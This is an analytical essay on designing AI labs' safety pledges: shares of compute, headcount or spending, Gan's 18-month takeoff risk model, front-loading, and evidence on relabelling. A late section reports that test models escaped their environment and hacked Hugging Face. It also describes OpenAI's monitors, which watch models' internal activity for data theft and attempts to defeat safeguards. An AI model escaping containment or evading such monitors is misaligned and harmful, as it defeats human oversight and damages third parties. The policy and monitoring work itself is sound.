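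The compute needed per experiment also matters more here than the value of *r*. Without AI researchers, year-3 output is 6.0 at *r* = −1, 9.5 at *r* = 0 and 12.4 at *r* = 0.5 if compute per experiment stays constant, but only 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 if it triples each year. A lab that can't estimate *r* can still list the experiments its safety team plans to run over the next three years and count how many need a frontier model, to see which part of the table is likely to apply.

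## Deciding whether the share should stay constant

The projections above keep the pledged percentage the same every year. A lab could also give safety a larger share early and a smaller one later, or hold most of the compute back until AI researchers are good enough to use it. Gan's preprint is mainly about whether compute for safety should come from customers or capability research, but Gan also works out when a lab should use that compute.

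### Risk over an 18-month takeoff

Gan models one lab from the point where AI can do a programmer's job to the point where it outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In the model, the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during this period is 75 percent.

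The chance of catastrophe per month, called the hazard, rises as models become more capable and falls as the lab learns more about safety. If *K* is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is e^(−*K*) times what it would be without any. A discovery therefore cuts the hazard by the same proportion in every later month. With 5 percent of compute, safety research adds 0.086 to *K* each month, enough to halve the hazard about every eight months if capability stood still. With a share *s*, the lab learns *y* times as fast, where

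*y* = 0.5 + 0.5(*s*/5%)^0.5

Under this rule, doubling the share to 10 percent raises learning by only about a fifth. *y* is 1.36 at a share of 14.8 percent and 1.64 at 25.8 percent.

Gan limits customers' losses, in the main case to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. That value rises with the square root of compute, so cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent leaves them with √(35.2/45), or 88.5 percent, of the value. If capability research keeps its 50 percent, safety can have 14.8 percent of compute throughout.

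### What front-loading gains

The table compares schedules that take all their extra safety compute from customers. Every schedule except the one in the first row takes the same 11.5 percent from them.

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Changed in six steps | 51.1% |
| Changed in twelve steps | 51.0% |

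A single drop in the safety share captures most of the gain. By Gan's formula for the dates, the share falls from 25.8 to 5 percent about 12 months into the 18-month period. The early phase lasts this long because capability grows slowly at first and then very fast. The twelve-step schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reaches 5 percent, the lowest share Gan allows, around month 15.

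Front-loading takes less value from customers per month because the lab has less compute early on and its models are worse. Cutting the customers' share to 24.2 percent reduces the value of their services by 27 percent for the first 12 months. Those months account for only about 43 percent of the value of the full 18 months, so the total loss is 11.5 percent.

By month 12, the lab with the falling share has learned as much as it would have in 19.8 months at a 5 percent share, compared with 16.5 months for the lab with a constant 14.8 percent. The falling share then makes the hazard 48 percent lower than at full speed, and the constant share makes it 31 percent lower. The constant share's reduction grows to 43 percent by month 18, but most of the hazard has passed by then. At full speed, almost nine tenths of the total hazard comes in the last six months.

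The lab doesn't have to time the drop precisely. If it adjusts the shares to match the timing, dropping anywhere between about month 6 and month 15 gives a probability of catastrophe between 52.1 and 53.7 percent. The size of the pledge matters more. Compared with a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, the twelve-step schedule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points. If customers can give up enough for a constant share of about 31 percent, the improvement shrinks to 4.9 points, and at about 46 percent it shrinks to 1.2 points.

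### When later spending would be better

In the model, early spending is attractive because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining risk, and because customers' share of compute becomes more valuable as the lab gets more chips and its models improve. Spending later would be better only if safety research became much more productive as AI advances.

Gan derives a minimum for that rise. Model quality increases tenfold over the period, and the value of services grows with the square root of quality, so better models alone make the customers' share √10, or about 3.16, times as valuable. Safety research must become more than 3.16 times as productive before its best share can rise relative to the customers' share. Even that may not be enough, because the productivity gain must also outpace the growth in compute and the decline in remaining risk.

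In the baseline, the productivity of safety research doesn't rise, while better models make capability research ten times as productive for the same compute. This seems too pessimistic about safety research, given that AI agents have already beaten human researchers on some narrow alignment tasks. However, if we put a tenfold rise in safety productivity into Gan's equations and use the full-speed hazard, using compute early is still better at every date.

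The baseline also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, which fits frontier experiments better than tests on finished models. If the half of learning that needs compute instead grows with the square root of the amount, growth in compute raises the value of safety's share and the customers' share equally, so it no longer favours either.

Changing both assumptions reverses the result for part of the period. If safety research becomes ten times as productive and learning grows with the square root of compute, the equations imply raising safety's share relative to the customers' during the early months. So deciding whether to front-load requires judging how much more a later chip-hour will achieve, which nobody has measured.

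Early knowledge may also go out of date. In the baseline, a discovery about today's models is just as useful for much stronger ones. If early discoveries lose half their protective effect by the end of the period, later research becomes more attractive. Among the cases Gan tested, safety's share could rise relative to customers' share only when this loss coincided with a threefold rise in productivity.

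### Missing researchers and assumed risks

Gan's model leaves out headcount, so a jump from 5 to 25.8 percent of compute raises learning by 64 percent for a team of any size. The CES function with *r* = −1 and *a* = 0.5 gives a similar gain at the start of the period, 68 percent for a team of fixed size. After a year the lab's compute has quadrupled, and if the safety team has grown by half, the CES gain is only 28 percent, while Gan's formula still gives 64 percent. The 28 percent figure assumes that the compute needed per experiment stays constant and that AI researchers don't make up for the shortage of people. That shortage is therefore another reason to reduce the share over time, but it also makes the gain from a high early share smaller than the table suggests.

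The risks are assumptions. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes the group's figure of 40 percent for the risk under stricter safety rules, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would bring the risk to that level. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require AI companies to use some percentage of their compute for outside customers and some for safety research.

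If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, meaning safety research was less productive, the twelve-step schedule would reduce the risk by 4.8 percentage points more than the constant share. If the pause lowered it to 30 percent, the difference would be 8.5 points. If the risk of catastrophe started at 25 percent instead of 75, and the pause cut the hazard in the same proportion, the constant share would reduce the risk to 16.3 percent and the twelve-step schedule would reduce it to 13.8 percent. Front-loading reduces the risk more in each case, but these figures can't be used to estimate how many percentage points of real risk a pledge would remove.

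### Choosing a share before the facts are in

A lab usually has to make its pledge before it knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in factors such as how productive the research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff. In three of them, safety work also advances AI capabilities (a capability spillover). Gan then finds the constant split of compute with the smallest worst-case loss, measured against the best constant split the lab could have chosen if it had known which possibility was true.

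At the main limit on customers' losses, the fixed split loses at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases without spillover. In those cases, customers' losses don't depend on how safety research works, and more safety compute lowers the risk in all of them, so the lab should give safety roughly as much compute as the limit allows. But even the right share may lower the risk very little. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is 96.8 percent with the fixed share and 97.9 percent without it.

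With spillover, the loss can reach 5.9 points if the lab can shift capability-research compute to customers once the takeoff ends. Spillover here means that each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Better models arrive sooner, which partly offsets what customers lose, so a lab that had known this could have chosen a larger safety share. A lab that is unsure about spillover could therefore promise a modest minimum and agree to raise it if its safety work turns out to speed up capability progress.

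These losses exclude the loss from keeping the share constant. In the baseline, a lab that knows everything but keeps a constant share does 6.7 points worse than it would with the twelve-step schedule. That is more than a lab loses through ignorance in any of the 13 cases.

### The case for saving compute

People who favour saving compute for later expect a chip-hour to do much more for safety once AI can carry out the research. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan like this, starting with a preparation phase that lasts until AI has roughly tripled the pace of research labour in AI development. It predicts that AI will be of limited help with safety work before then. Later, the lab pauses and works on safety until it has used up its lead over its rivals.

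A safety team at a growing lab can get much more compute by deferring part of its share. If the lab's compute triples every year, a team that gives up one percentage point this year for one point next year receives three times as many chip-hours as it gave up. The later point also takes more chip-hours away from customers or capability research, so the lab has a stronger reason to go back on the deal.

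This plan conflicts with Gan's results less than it seems, because the 18 months start when AI can already do a programmer's job. A lab could save compute until that point and use much of it right after. The harder disagreement is about what a safety team can usefully do before then.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating procedures that people have designed, such as a standard set of safety tests, from automating research itself, including the choice of ideas. Its author thought labs could already automate much of the procedural work, doubted that the AI systems of the time could do the research, and wanted people to prepare for systems that could. A lab that saves all its safety compute for later may then have capable AI researchers but no good tests for them to work on. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* urges funders to encourage projects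 that could each spend more than $100 million on AI labour for safety. Its author expects powerful AI soon, which would leave less time to benefit from waiting.

The closest quantitative work on saving is about donors' money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models funders who can invest their money or spend it on safety research and on influence over AI developers. The best plan is to spend 5 to 35 percent of the capital each year, depending on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and how hard it is to make safe. When AGI is expected soon, saving is best only in unusual conditions, such as when success is unlikely now but would become much more likely after some decades of preparation.

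The same model includes a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know it is coming. If the alarm gives them time to spend a fifth of their money in a final year, the best plan becomes 56 percent more valuable. Surprisingly, the alarm also raises the amount they should spend beforehand. These results depend on the modellers' guesses. They also apply to money, which can earn interest, whereas unused chip-hours expire unless the lab lets the team carry them forward. Even so, they weaken the claim that expecting a useful moment later is enough reason to wait.

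The lab may also never deliver the compute it pledged. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in the first year of its pledge, so the team could not have used compute saved for the last year. Front-loading gives a safety team more of the compute before the lab's managers or priorities change.

### Four shapes for a pledge

The projection from the previous section can show how much depends on AI researchers. As before, the lab's compute triples each year, the safety team grows by half, *r* = −1, and the compute needed per experiment stays constant. Suppose AI researchers are no use before year 3, when five units of compute may or may not start to replace one unit of headcount. The table shows safety research as a multiple of the team's output in year 0 with a 5 percent share.

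| Schedule | Share in years 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Total research, years 0–2 | Year 3 without AI researchers | Year 3 with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 8%, 6%, 4%, 2% | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Constant | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Rising | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% | 6.1 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| Stepped | 4%, 4%, 4%, then 8% if AI researchers work, otherwise 4% | 6.2 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

Over the four years, the falling schedule uses 23 units of compute, the constant one 40 and the rising one 57. If AI systems never become useful researchers, the falling schedule looks efficient, because it produces only about 5 percent less research than the constant one with 42 percent less compute. If they do, it leaves the team with little compute just when compute has become most useful. The rising schedule leaves the team short of compute early on, and in year 0 the team does little more than half as much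 research as it would with a constant share.

A constant share is a compromise between these bets. The same 5 percent also accomplishes more as AI systems get better at research, though they speed up capability research too. A commenter in the online discussion *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that the outcome depends on whether capabilities or alignment is harder to advance, and guesses that the chance of success keeps rising as a lab puts more resources into alignment.

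A stepped share avoids some of the guesswork by making the percentage depend on what AI can do. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draw up guidelines before anyone needs them. The guidelines would set thresholds of risk from automated AI research and describe how labs could move researchers as well as compute into safety once the risk reaches them. IFP isn't asking labs to commit to particular thresholds yet. It also argues that thresholds could help people who disagree about the pace of AI to reach a compromise, presumably because those who expect slow progress expect the thresholds never to be reached.

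Milestones also work better than dates when nobody knows how fast AI will advance. In Gan's scenario, the drop at month 12 comes after 30 percent of the gain in capability. If the takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, only about 6 percent of the gain would have happened by month 12, so a drop fixed to that date would come far too early.

Gan's best schedule lowers the share at a milestone, while IFP's approach would raise it. The two are compatible if the lab raises the share when AI researchers become useful and lowers it once little danger remains. But lowering it by mistake is probably the more dangerous error. In Gan's baseline, the danger ends with the takeoff, and a real lab can't count on that.

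If the lab plans to raise the share at a milestone, the milestone should measure whether AI can do safety research, since progress in programming or mathematics may not carry over. In the example, raising the share from 4 to 8 percent in year 3 takes another 21.6 units of compute. This adds 4.1 to the year's output if AI can do safety research, but 0.4 if it can't, and most of the extra compute is then idle.

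## Choosing between compute, headcount and spending

Every schedule in the last section sets safety's share of a lab's compute, but a lab could instead pledge a share of its headcount or spending. One way to compare the three is to ask how a lab would meet each pledge to the letter while sacrificing as little as possible of its other aims. Most labs would probably act in better faith than that, but a pledge matters most when managers are under pressure, and they will then look for the easiest way to comply.

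### The cheapest way to keep each promise

A lab that has promised compute can deliver every chip-hour and still keep its safety team small. Good researchers are hard to find, and the lab would rather have them working on its next model. It can also hand over the hours it values least, at night or on its oldest chips, unless the pledge rules this out.

A lab that has promised headcount can hire the people and then refuse them compute, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team. It can hire beginners, because a new graduate and a leading scientist each count as one person. It can also relabel existing jobs. Checking whether a chatbot follows instructions could plausibly be called safety work, so the lab can count an engineer who already does this just by changing their job title.

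A lab that pledges spending can choose its mix of people and compute. This is the pledge's main attraction, because the lab has to spend the money anyway and gains little from a lopsided team. But the lab also decides which expenses count as safety and what price to put on its own compute. Salaries appear on a payroll, whereas a lab buys compute in bulk and shares it out internally. Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Gan. It would therefore have to invent a price before it could say what a safety experiment had cost.

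### Ten units of money

The CES function can show how much the mix of compute and headcount matters. Suppose a unit of each costs 1, and a lab spends 10 on safety. With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −1, output is 2*CH*/(*C* + *H*). If the lab buys 5 units of each, output is 2 × 25/10 = 5. If it buys 9 units of one and 1 of the other, output is 2 × 9/10 = 1.8, whichever input it buys more of, because the formula weights the two equally.

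A compute pledge can leave safety work with too few researchers, while a headcount pledge can leave it with too little compute. The losses can be equally large, and recorded spending is 10 in both cases. How much is lost depends on how easily one input can replace the other.

| | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| *r* = −1 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| *r* = 0 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |
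| *r* = 0.5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With *r* = −1, a split of 9 and 1 loses almost two thirds of the possible output, compared with a fifth when *r* = 0.5. The choice of the pledge's unit therefore matters much less if compute readily replaces researchers, but the estimates of *r* are too uncertain to rely on that.

The middle column is more encouraging, since even at *r* = −1 a split of 7 and 3 loses only 16 percent. A pledge doesn't have to specify the ideal ratio of chips to people, which nobody knows, as long as it rules out extreme splits.

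A high price for compute can reduce the safety team's output as much as a bad mix of compute and staff. If the lab splits its 10 units of money evenly between the two but charges the team 2 for each unit of compute instead of 1, the team gets 2.5 units of compute instead of 5. At *r* = −1 its output falls from 5 to 3.3, although the lab still records spending of 10.

A lab also distorts the choice if it prices its compute too low. Gan infers from the prospectus that Anthropic sells less compute than customers would buy, to keep some for research, so it must value a unit of research compute above the revenue it would earn. Suppose a lab records a unit of compute at 1 in its accounts, but its managers privately value it at 4. They can meet a spending pledge of 10 by giving up 10 units of compute, which they value at 40, or by paying 10 in salaries. They will lean towards salaries, and the safety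 team may end up with plenty of staff but little compute.

### When compute gets cheaper

Prices also change during a pledge. In the earlier projection, a lab's compute tripled each year while its safety team grew by half. Suppose the lab triples its compute by doubling its spending on it each year while the price per unit falls by a third, and that pay stays the same. By year 3, a unit of compute costs about 30% of its original price.

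To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that the whole lab, like its safety team, starts by spending equal amounts on compute and staff, although real labs spend more on compute. The safety team starts with 1 unit of each input and a budget of 2, and the lab's total headcount grows by half each year. By year 3, the lab's total spending has grown 5.7-fold, so a constant share gives the safety team a budget of 11.4. The table shows the results at *r* = −1 if the lab does no more than it promised.

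| Constant share of | Compute | Headcount | Cost to the lab | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, with no hiring | 27 | 1 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| Headcount, with no extra compute | 1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Compute and headcount | 27 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| Spending, in the best mix | 13.5 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 9.5 |

The compute pledge costs the lab more than twice as much as the headcount pledge but produces only a quarter more research. Neither pledge produces much research without the other input.

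The bottom two rows cost the same, but the spending pledge produces over 50 percent more research. Because compute is so cheap, a team that needs both compute and staff gets more from moving money into salaries, and the best mix puts about 35 percent of the budget into compute. If *r* were 0.5, the best mix would put 77 percent into compute, and output would be 12.4, almost the same as under constant shares of both. A lab with a spending pledge doesn't need to know *r* in advance, because it can adjust the mix each year if its managers can tell whether the latest chips or the latest hires added more to the research.

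To reach 9.5, the team would have to nearly double every year for three years. If the lab can't find more people than in the projection, it will put the remaining money into compute and get 6.0. It might instead bid up pay. If it pays twice as much for the same 3.4 units of headcount, it still keeps its promise, but it has 4.6 left for compute and output is 5.5.

### Proposals in money and in compute

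In the most prominent call for a share of spending, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

One reason they gave was that companies were putting far more resources into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that developers can advance capabilities by using more computing power to train bigger models, but can't solve the main safety problems that way, because those need dedicated research and engineering. More research would probably help, since few people had worked on many of these problems, although some might need breakthroughs that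 would not arrive in time.

This point is about compute for training bigger models, not for safety experiments, so it is not an argument against compute pledges. It does imply that somebody has to pay for researchers. A budget is also a unit that everyone the paper addresses can use, including public funders, who may own no chips and employ no researchers.

Bengio and colleagues define the purpose very broadly, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also work to reduce bias and to defend society against cyberattacks and biological threats. A company with large security and content-policy teams could count much of its existing work. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much as safety.

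A third is also more than a large lab could sensibly spend on people. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use. A third of that is roughly $4 billion, before counting research salaries. If a safety researcher cost $1 million a year, Anthropic would have to employ about 4,000 to spend it all on staff, more than ten times Olson's estimate of the safety staff at four leading labs combined. Most of the money would have to go on compute, so a spending pledge of this size would nearly be a compute pledge.

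The AI Futures Project has suggested minimum shares for customers and for safety, both measured in compute. According to Gan's summary, which gives no percentages, only transparent research would count towards the safety share, and regulators would also limit which models a lab may use for research and cap the risk each month. The group gives its reasons for slowing down in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Semafor describes as a call for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research so that the industry can prepare for safe development.

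The restriction to transparent research is presumably meant to deal with the problem of labels. Under Plan A, nearly all frontier research would be open. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, anyone could see almost everything a lab's researchers see, apart from the models' weights and some other sensitive data, and could run any experiment those researchers can run. Outsiders, including scientists at rival companies, could then point out work that broke the spirit of a rule, even if nobody had defined every case in advance. The author supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets.

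Openness could also make a compute floor more productive. In the year-3 example, a lab that delivers 27 units of compute to a team of 1 gets an output of 1.9. If outside researchers could use the same compute and added 2.4 units of headcount, output would be 6.0, the same as if the lab had hired them. It is unclear whether Plan A would give outsiders free access to the pledged compute. If they had to buy their own, most academics couldn't afford a frontier experiment.

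Proposals for a share of headcount seem to be much rarer. IFP wants labs to move researchers as well as compute, but it doesn't set a share of either. One reason may be that a headcount floor would be hard to meet. By Olson's rough count, 3.4 percent of employees at four leading labs work on safety. A floor of 10 percent would require about 730 more people, which is more than the total in the field survey cited earlier. Even if that survey missed many people, the labs could not fill those posts from existing specialists. They would have to retrain capability researchers, which might be a good thing, or reclassify them as safety staff without changing their work.

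### What firms did at a spending threshold

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence on how companies respond when a benefit depends on a ratio. It studies InnoCom, a programme that lowers the profit tax of firms that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D). Until 2008 the threshold was 5 percent, and qualifying firms paid 15 percent tax instead of 33. A reform then set the standard rate at 25 percent and introduced thresholds of 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones.

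The lower tax rate applies to all of a firm's profit, so the last bit of research spending needed to reach the threshold can save the firm a lot of tax. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and R&D of 7.5 million spends 2.5 percent of its sales on R&D. If it reports another 1.5 million, it reaches the 3 percent threshold and saves 3 million in tax.

The economists used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms in each size group clustered only just above their own group's threshold. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks before the reform, did not cluster until they lost them. These patterns are hard to explain by anything other than the tax.

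To estimate the response, the economists worked out what the distribution would have looked like without a threshold by fitting a smooth curve to firms too far from it to be affected. In 2011, the programme raised average reported R&D near the threshold by about 25 percent among large firms, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. These averages include many firms that could have joined that year but didn't, including about half of the eligible large firms.

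Some of the increase in reported R&D was relabelling. Chinese accounts treat R&D as part of administrative expenses, alongside office equipment, business travel and managers' salaries, so a firm can reclassify other costs as R&D without doing any more research. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds. Among large firms they fell by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D those firms needed to qualify.

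Chen and colleagues estimated relabelling with a model fitted to the data for large firms, because the drop alone also reflects differences between firms that choose to join and those that don't. In the model, firms can either do more research or relabel costs. They estimate that relabelled costs made up an average of 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating firms reported, ranging from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median participating firm.

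The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported R&D, including what firms would have done anyway, so the relabelled share of the increase must be higher. If a firm would have spent 100 without the programme and matches both estimates, its real R&D rises to 116.4 and it reports 153.6. Relabelling then accounts for about 37 of the 53.6 reported increase, or roughly 70 percent. This is only a rough guide, because it combines an average with a median, which may describe different firms, but it suggests that a threshold can produce real research and still make the growth look about three times as large as it is.

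Some firms relabeled more than others. Under the model, overstating R&D by a little is easy, but larger overstatements quickly get much harder, and firms relabel more when they struggle to expand their real research. An AI lab that can't recruit safety researchers quickly is in much the same position. It would be most tempted to relabel if it were already close to its pledge, because reclassifying a few projects would be enough to meet it.

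The economists also looked for firms that had understated their sales, another way to raise the ratio, and found none. Customers have invoices that document a firm's sales, and managers like to report high sales because their superiors judge them by it. But only the firm itself decides whether a manager's salary is R&D. Similarly, a lab's suppliers have records of its total spending on compute, while the division between safety and capability research exists mainly in the lab's own records. If the Chinese experience is a guide, the total on which a compute or spending pledge is based will be more reliable than the part the lab assigns to safety.

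InnoCom also required R&D workers to make up 10 percent of a firm's workforce. The economists say that tax authorities find it hard to verify who does what at a firm. The study treats the requirement as a general cost of joining, not as a sharp threshold like the one for spending. It doesn't estimate how many firms relabeled jobs as R&D, so it neither proves that headcount is easier to manipulate than spending nor gives reason to think it is harder.

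The percentages won't carry over to AI. Chinese firms faced special audits and could save large sums in tax, whereas a lab that makes a voluntary pledge has no such audits or tax savings and mainly stands to improve its reputation. Firms relabelled more when the reward was stronger. With a 6 percent threshold, the model predicts that cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent would raise the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

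### What compute pledges have going for them

Still, there are good reasons to pledge compute, as OpenAI did. Compute is detectable and countable, as Gan notes, and a chip-hour is much more uniform than a researcher-year. Converting old chips into H100 equivalents is routine, but nobody has a method for calculating how many graduates equal one leading scientist. A lab also can't inflate the amount of compute by raising its internal price.

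A lab can also offer compute that others can't. A charity or university can pay a safety researcher's salary, but it can hardly supply thousands of chips in one place and access to an unreleased model. Inside the lab, every team wants more compute, so a safety team without a formal claim to it depends on the goodwill of managers who have models to finish. A safety team that already has good people but keeps losing arguments over compute needs a compute pledge.

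A compute pledge may also help a lab recruit, which OpenAI seems to have had in mind in 2023. If the compute attracts staff, the safety team is less likely to end up with too few people to use it. This depends on whether recruits believe the pledge, and OpenAI's record has probably made other labs' pledges harder to believe.

Automation may be the strongest reason to pledge compute rather than headcount. In the earlier example, the lab that keeps its compute share for three years and hires nobody has a team of 1, 27 units of compute and an output of 1.9. If AI systems become able to do research, and five units of compute can do the work of one unit of headcount (*b* = 0.2), the team should use about 17 units to run them and 10 for experiments. This more than triples its output, to 6.1, with no new staff. The lab that promised headcount gains nothing from the same advance, because its team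 has only 1 unit of compute and needs all of it for experiments.

In this example, people would still be cheaper than AI researchers if the lab could find them. At a price of 0.30, five units of compute cost about 1.5, while a unit of headcount costs 1. A year later, the price of compute falls to just under 0.20, which makes AI researchers slightly cheaper than people. From then on, a headcount floor would make the lab hire people for work it could buy more cheaply as compute. This assumes someone can check the agents' work. If checking takes much of a person's time, a team of 1 won't get near 6.1, and the headcount floor keeps more of its value.

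### Promising people and compute together

A lab could pledge both a share of its headcount to safety and a minimum amount of compute for each safety researcher. This ensures that the lab has safety researchers and compute for them to use. How well it works depends on how high the lab sets the minimum.

The table reuses the year-3 example, with a headcount of 3.4 and *r* = −1. By then, the lab as a whole has 8 units of compute per unit of headcount, up from 1 at the start. The last column shows output if the compute needed for each experiment has tripled every year, as it might for a team that trains frontier models.

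| Minimum compute per researcher | Cost to the lab | Output | Output if experiments need 27 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, as in year 0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 units | 5.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 units (half the lab's average) | 7.4 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 units (the lab's average) | 11.4 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

If experiments stay small, a compute minimum of 2 units gives three quarters of the output that constant shares of both inputs would give, for less than half the money. The fixed compute share buys a lot of compute that adds little output. But if experiments grow with the frontier, a minimum fixed in chip-hours leaves the team unable to do its work, and even a minimum set at half the lab's average leaves it producing less than in year 0.

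A minimum tied to the lab's average compute per researcher is safer than a fixed number, because it rises with the scale of the lab's own research. A team that trains large models should insist on close to the full average, while one that mostly tests finished models could accept a fraction of it.

If the pledge only sets a ratio of compute to researchers, the lab can meet it by letting staff leave, so the pledge also needs to set a share of headcount. If the minimum ratio is an average, the lab can give nearly all the compute to three people whose work also improves its products. Leaving posts vacant for a year would reduce both the compute and headcount obligations, unless the pledge counts the posts the lab should have filled.

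A pledge that covers both headcount and compute offers little protection against relabeling existing work as safety. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety, promises to raise that number to 100 and give each of them at least the average amount of compute. If it gives 60 capability researchers a new title and lets them keep their compute, it meets both parts of the pledge without changing anybody's work. To prevent this, the pledge needs a definition of safety work that someone outside the lab can apply.

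The alternative is to pledge a share of spending and require at least a quarter of the money to go to each input. With 10 units of money and equal prices, the worst permitted split is 7.5 and 2.5. At *r* = −1, this split produces 3.75, or 75 percent of the best possible output. Without the requirement, the lab could choose 9 and 1, which would produce only 1.8. At *r* = 0.5, the worst permitted split produces 93 percent of the best possible output. The lab can still adapt as prices change, and nobody has to determine *r* first.

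This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. At the year-3 price, a lab that put three quarters of its budget of 11.4 into compute would have 29 units of compute and 2.8 of headcount, for an output of 5.2 when 9.5 was possible. The minimum for staff should therefore rise over time if people are the scarce input. The price of compute also needs an outside reference, such as the average the lab pays its suppliers. Otherwise, the lab can shrink the compute part by overcharging for it.

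Some labs could make a simpler pledge. For a team with 27 units of compute and a headcount of 1, another unit of compute would raise output by less than 0.003, while another unit of headcount would raise it by 1.8. A promise to hire would help that team more than a pledge of any share of the lab's compute. If a lab has hired well but turned down its safety team's requests for compute, a promise of compute would be better.

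## Writing the terms and checking that they are kept

Once a lab has chosen a unit and a share, it must word the pledge so that managers under pressure can't reinterpret it and outsiders can tell whether the lab has kept it. The clauses discussed here mostly concern compute, but a lab that also pledges headcount needs nearly all of them.

### The base and the period

OpenAI's 2023 pledge was ambiguous about exactly which compute it covered and when the safety team would get it. The simplest base for a pledge is the compute a lab has on the day it signs. An auditor needs to verify that amount only once, but if the lab is growing, the pledged compute soon becomes a trivial share of its total.

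A base that grows with the lab avoids this, but the lab won't know its total for the year until the year is over. If it uses last year's total instead and its compute triples every year, a 5 percent pledge gives safety only 1.7 percent of this year's compute. Using the previous quarter's total raises the share to 3.8 percent of the current quarter's compute. The lab can close the gap completely by allocating compute according to a forecast and correcting for any forecast error a quarter later.

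The base should be the lab's total compute, including the compute that serves customers, because the lab can't shrink that total by changing labels. Suppose a lab with 100 units instead pledges 10 percent of the 60 it uses for research. If it then reclassifies 20 of those 60 as internal use of its models, the pledge shrinks from 6 units to 4.

The lab also has to define a unit of compute. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic describes training and running Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Each family needs its own software, which is expensive and difficult to build. The lab can convert all these chips into H100 equivalents, but a safety team whose code runs only on Nvidia chips can't use the same amount of compute on Google's. The safety team should get the same mix of chips as the capability researchers, or be allowed to choose.

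A yearly minimum would let the lab deliver all the pledged compute in December. A quarterly minimum suits labs that set their budgets every quarter, and it makes a shortfall visible within months. But some experiments need a large amount of compute at once, so the terms should let the safety team save up several quarters' compute for one experiment without allowing the lab to deliver late.

### What counts as safety research

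OpenAI's new monitoring system shows why a lab needs to define safety research narrowly. The company expanded its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass suspicious cases to a series of automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of compute to look for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

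OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It requires monitoring of all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

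Suppose a lab has promised "safety" 20 units of compute a year, a fifth of the 100 units it had when it made the pledge. A year later it uses 300 units. If it uses 20 of them to monitor another 100, it has kept its promise without running any safety experiments. The monitoring and the work it covers take up 40 percent of the lab's compute. When the lab reaches 900 units, it can keep the promise in the same way with only 13 percent.

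A pledge of 20 percent of current compute is harder to meet this way, because even monitoring everything would take only about 17 percent of the total. But filters on customers' conversations and routine tests before each release could make up the difference.

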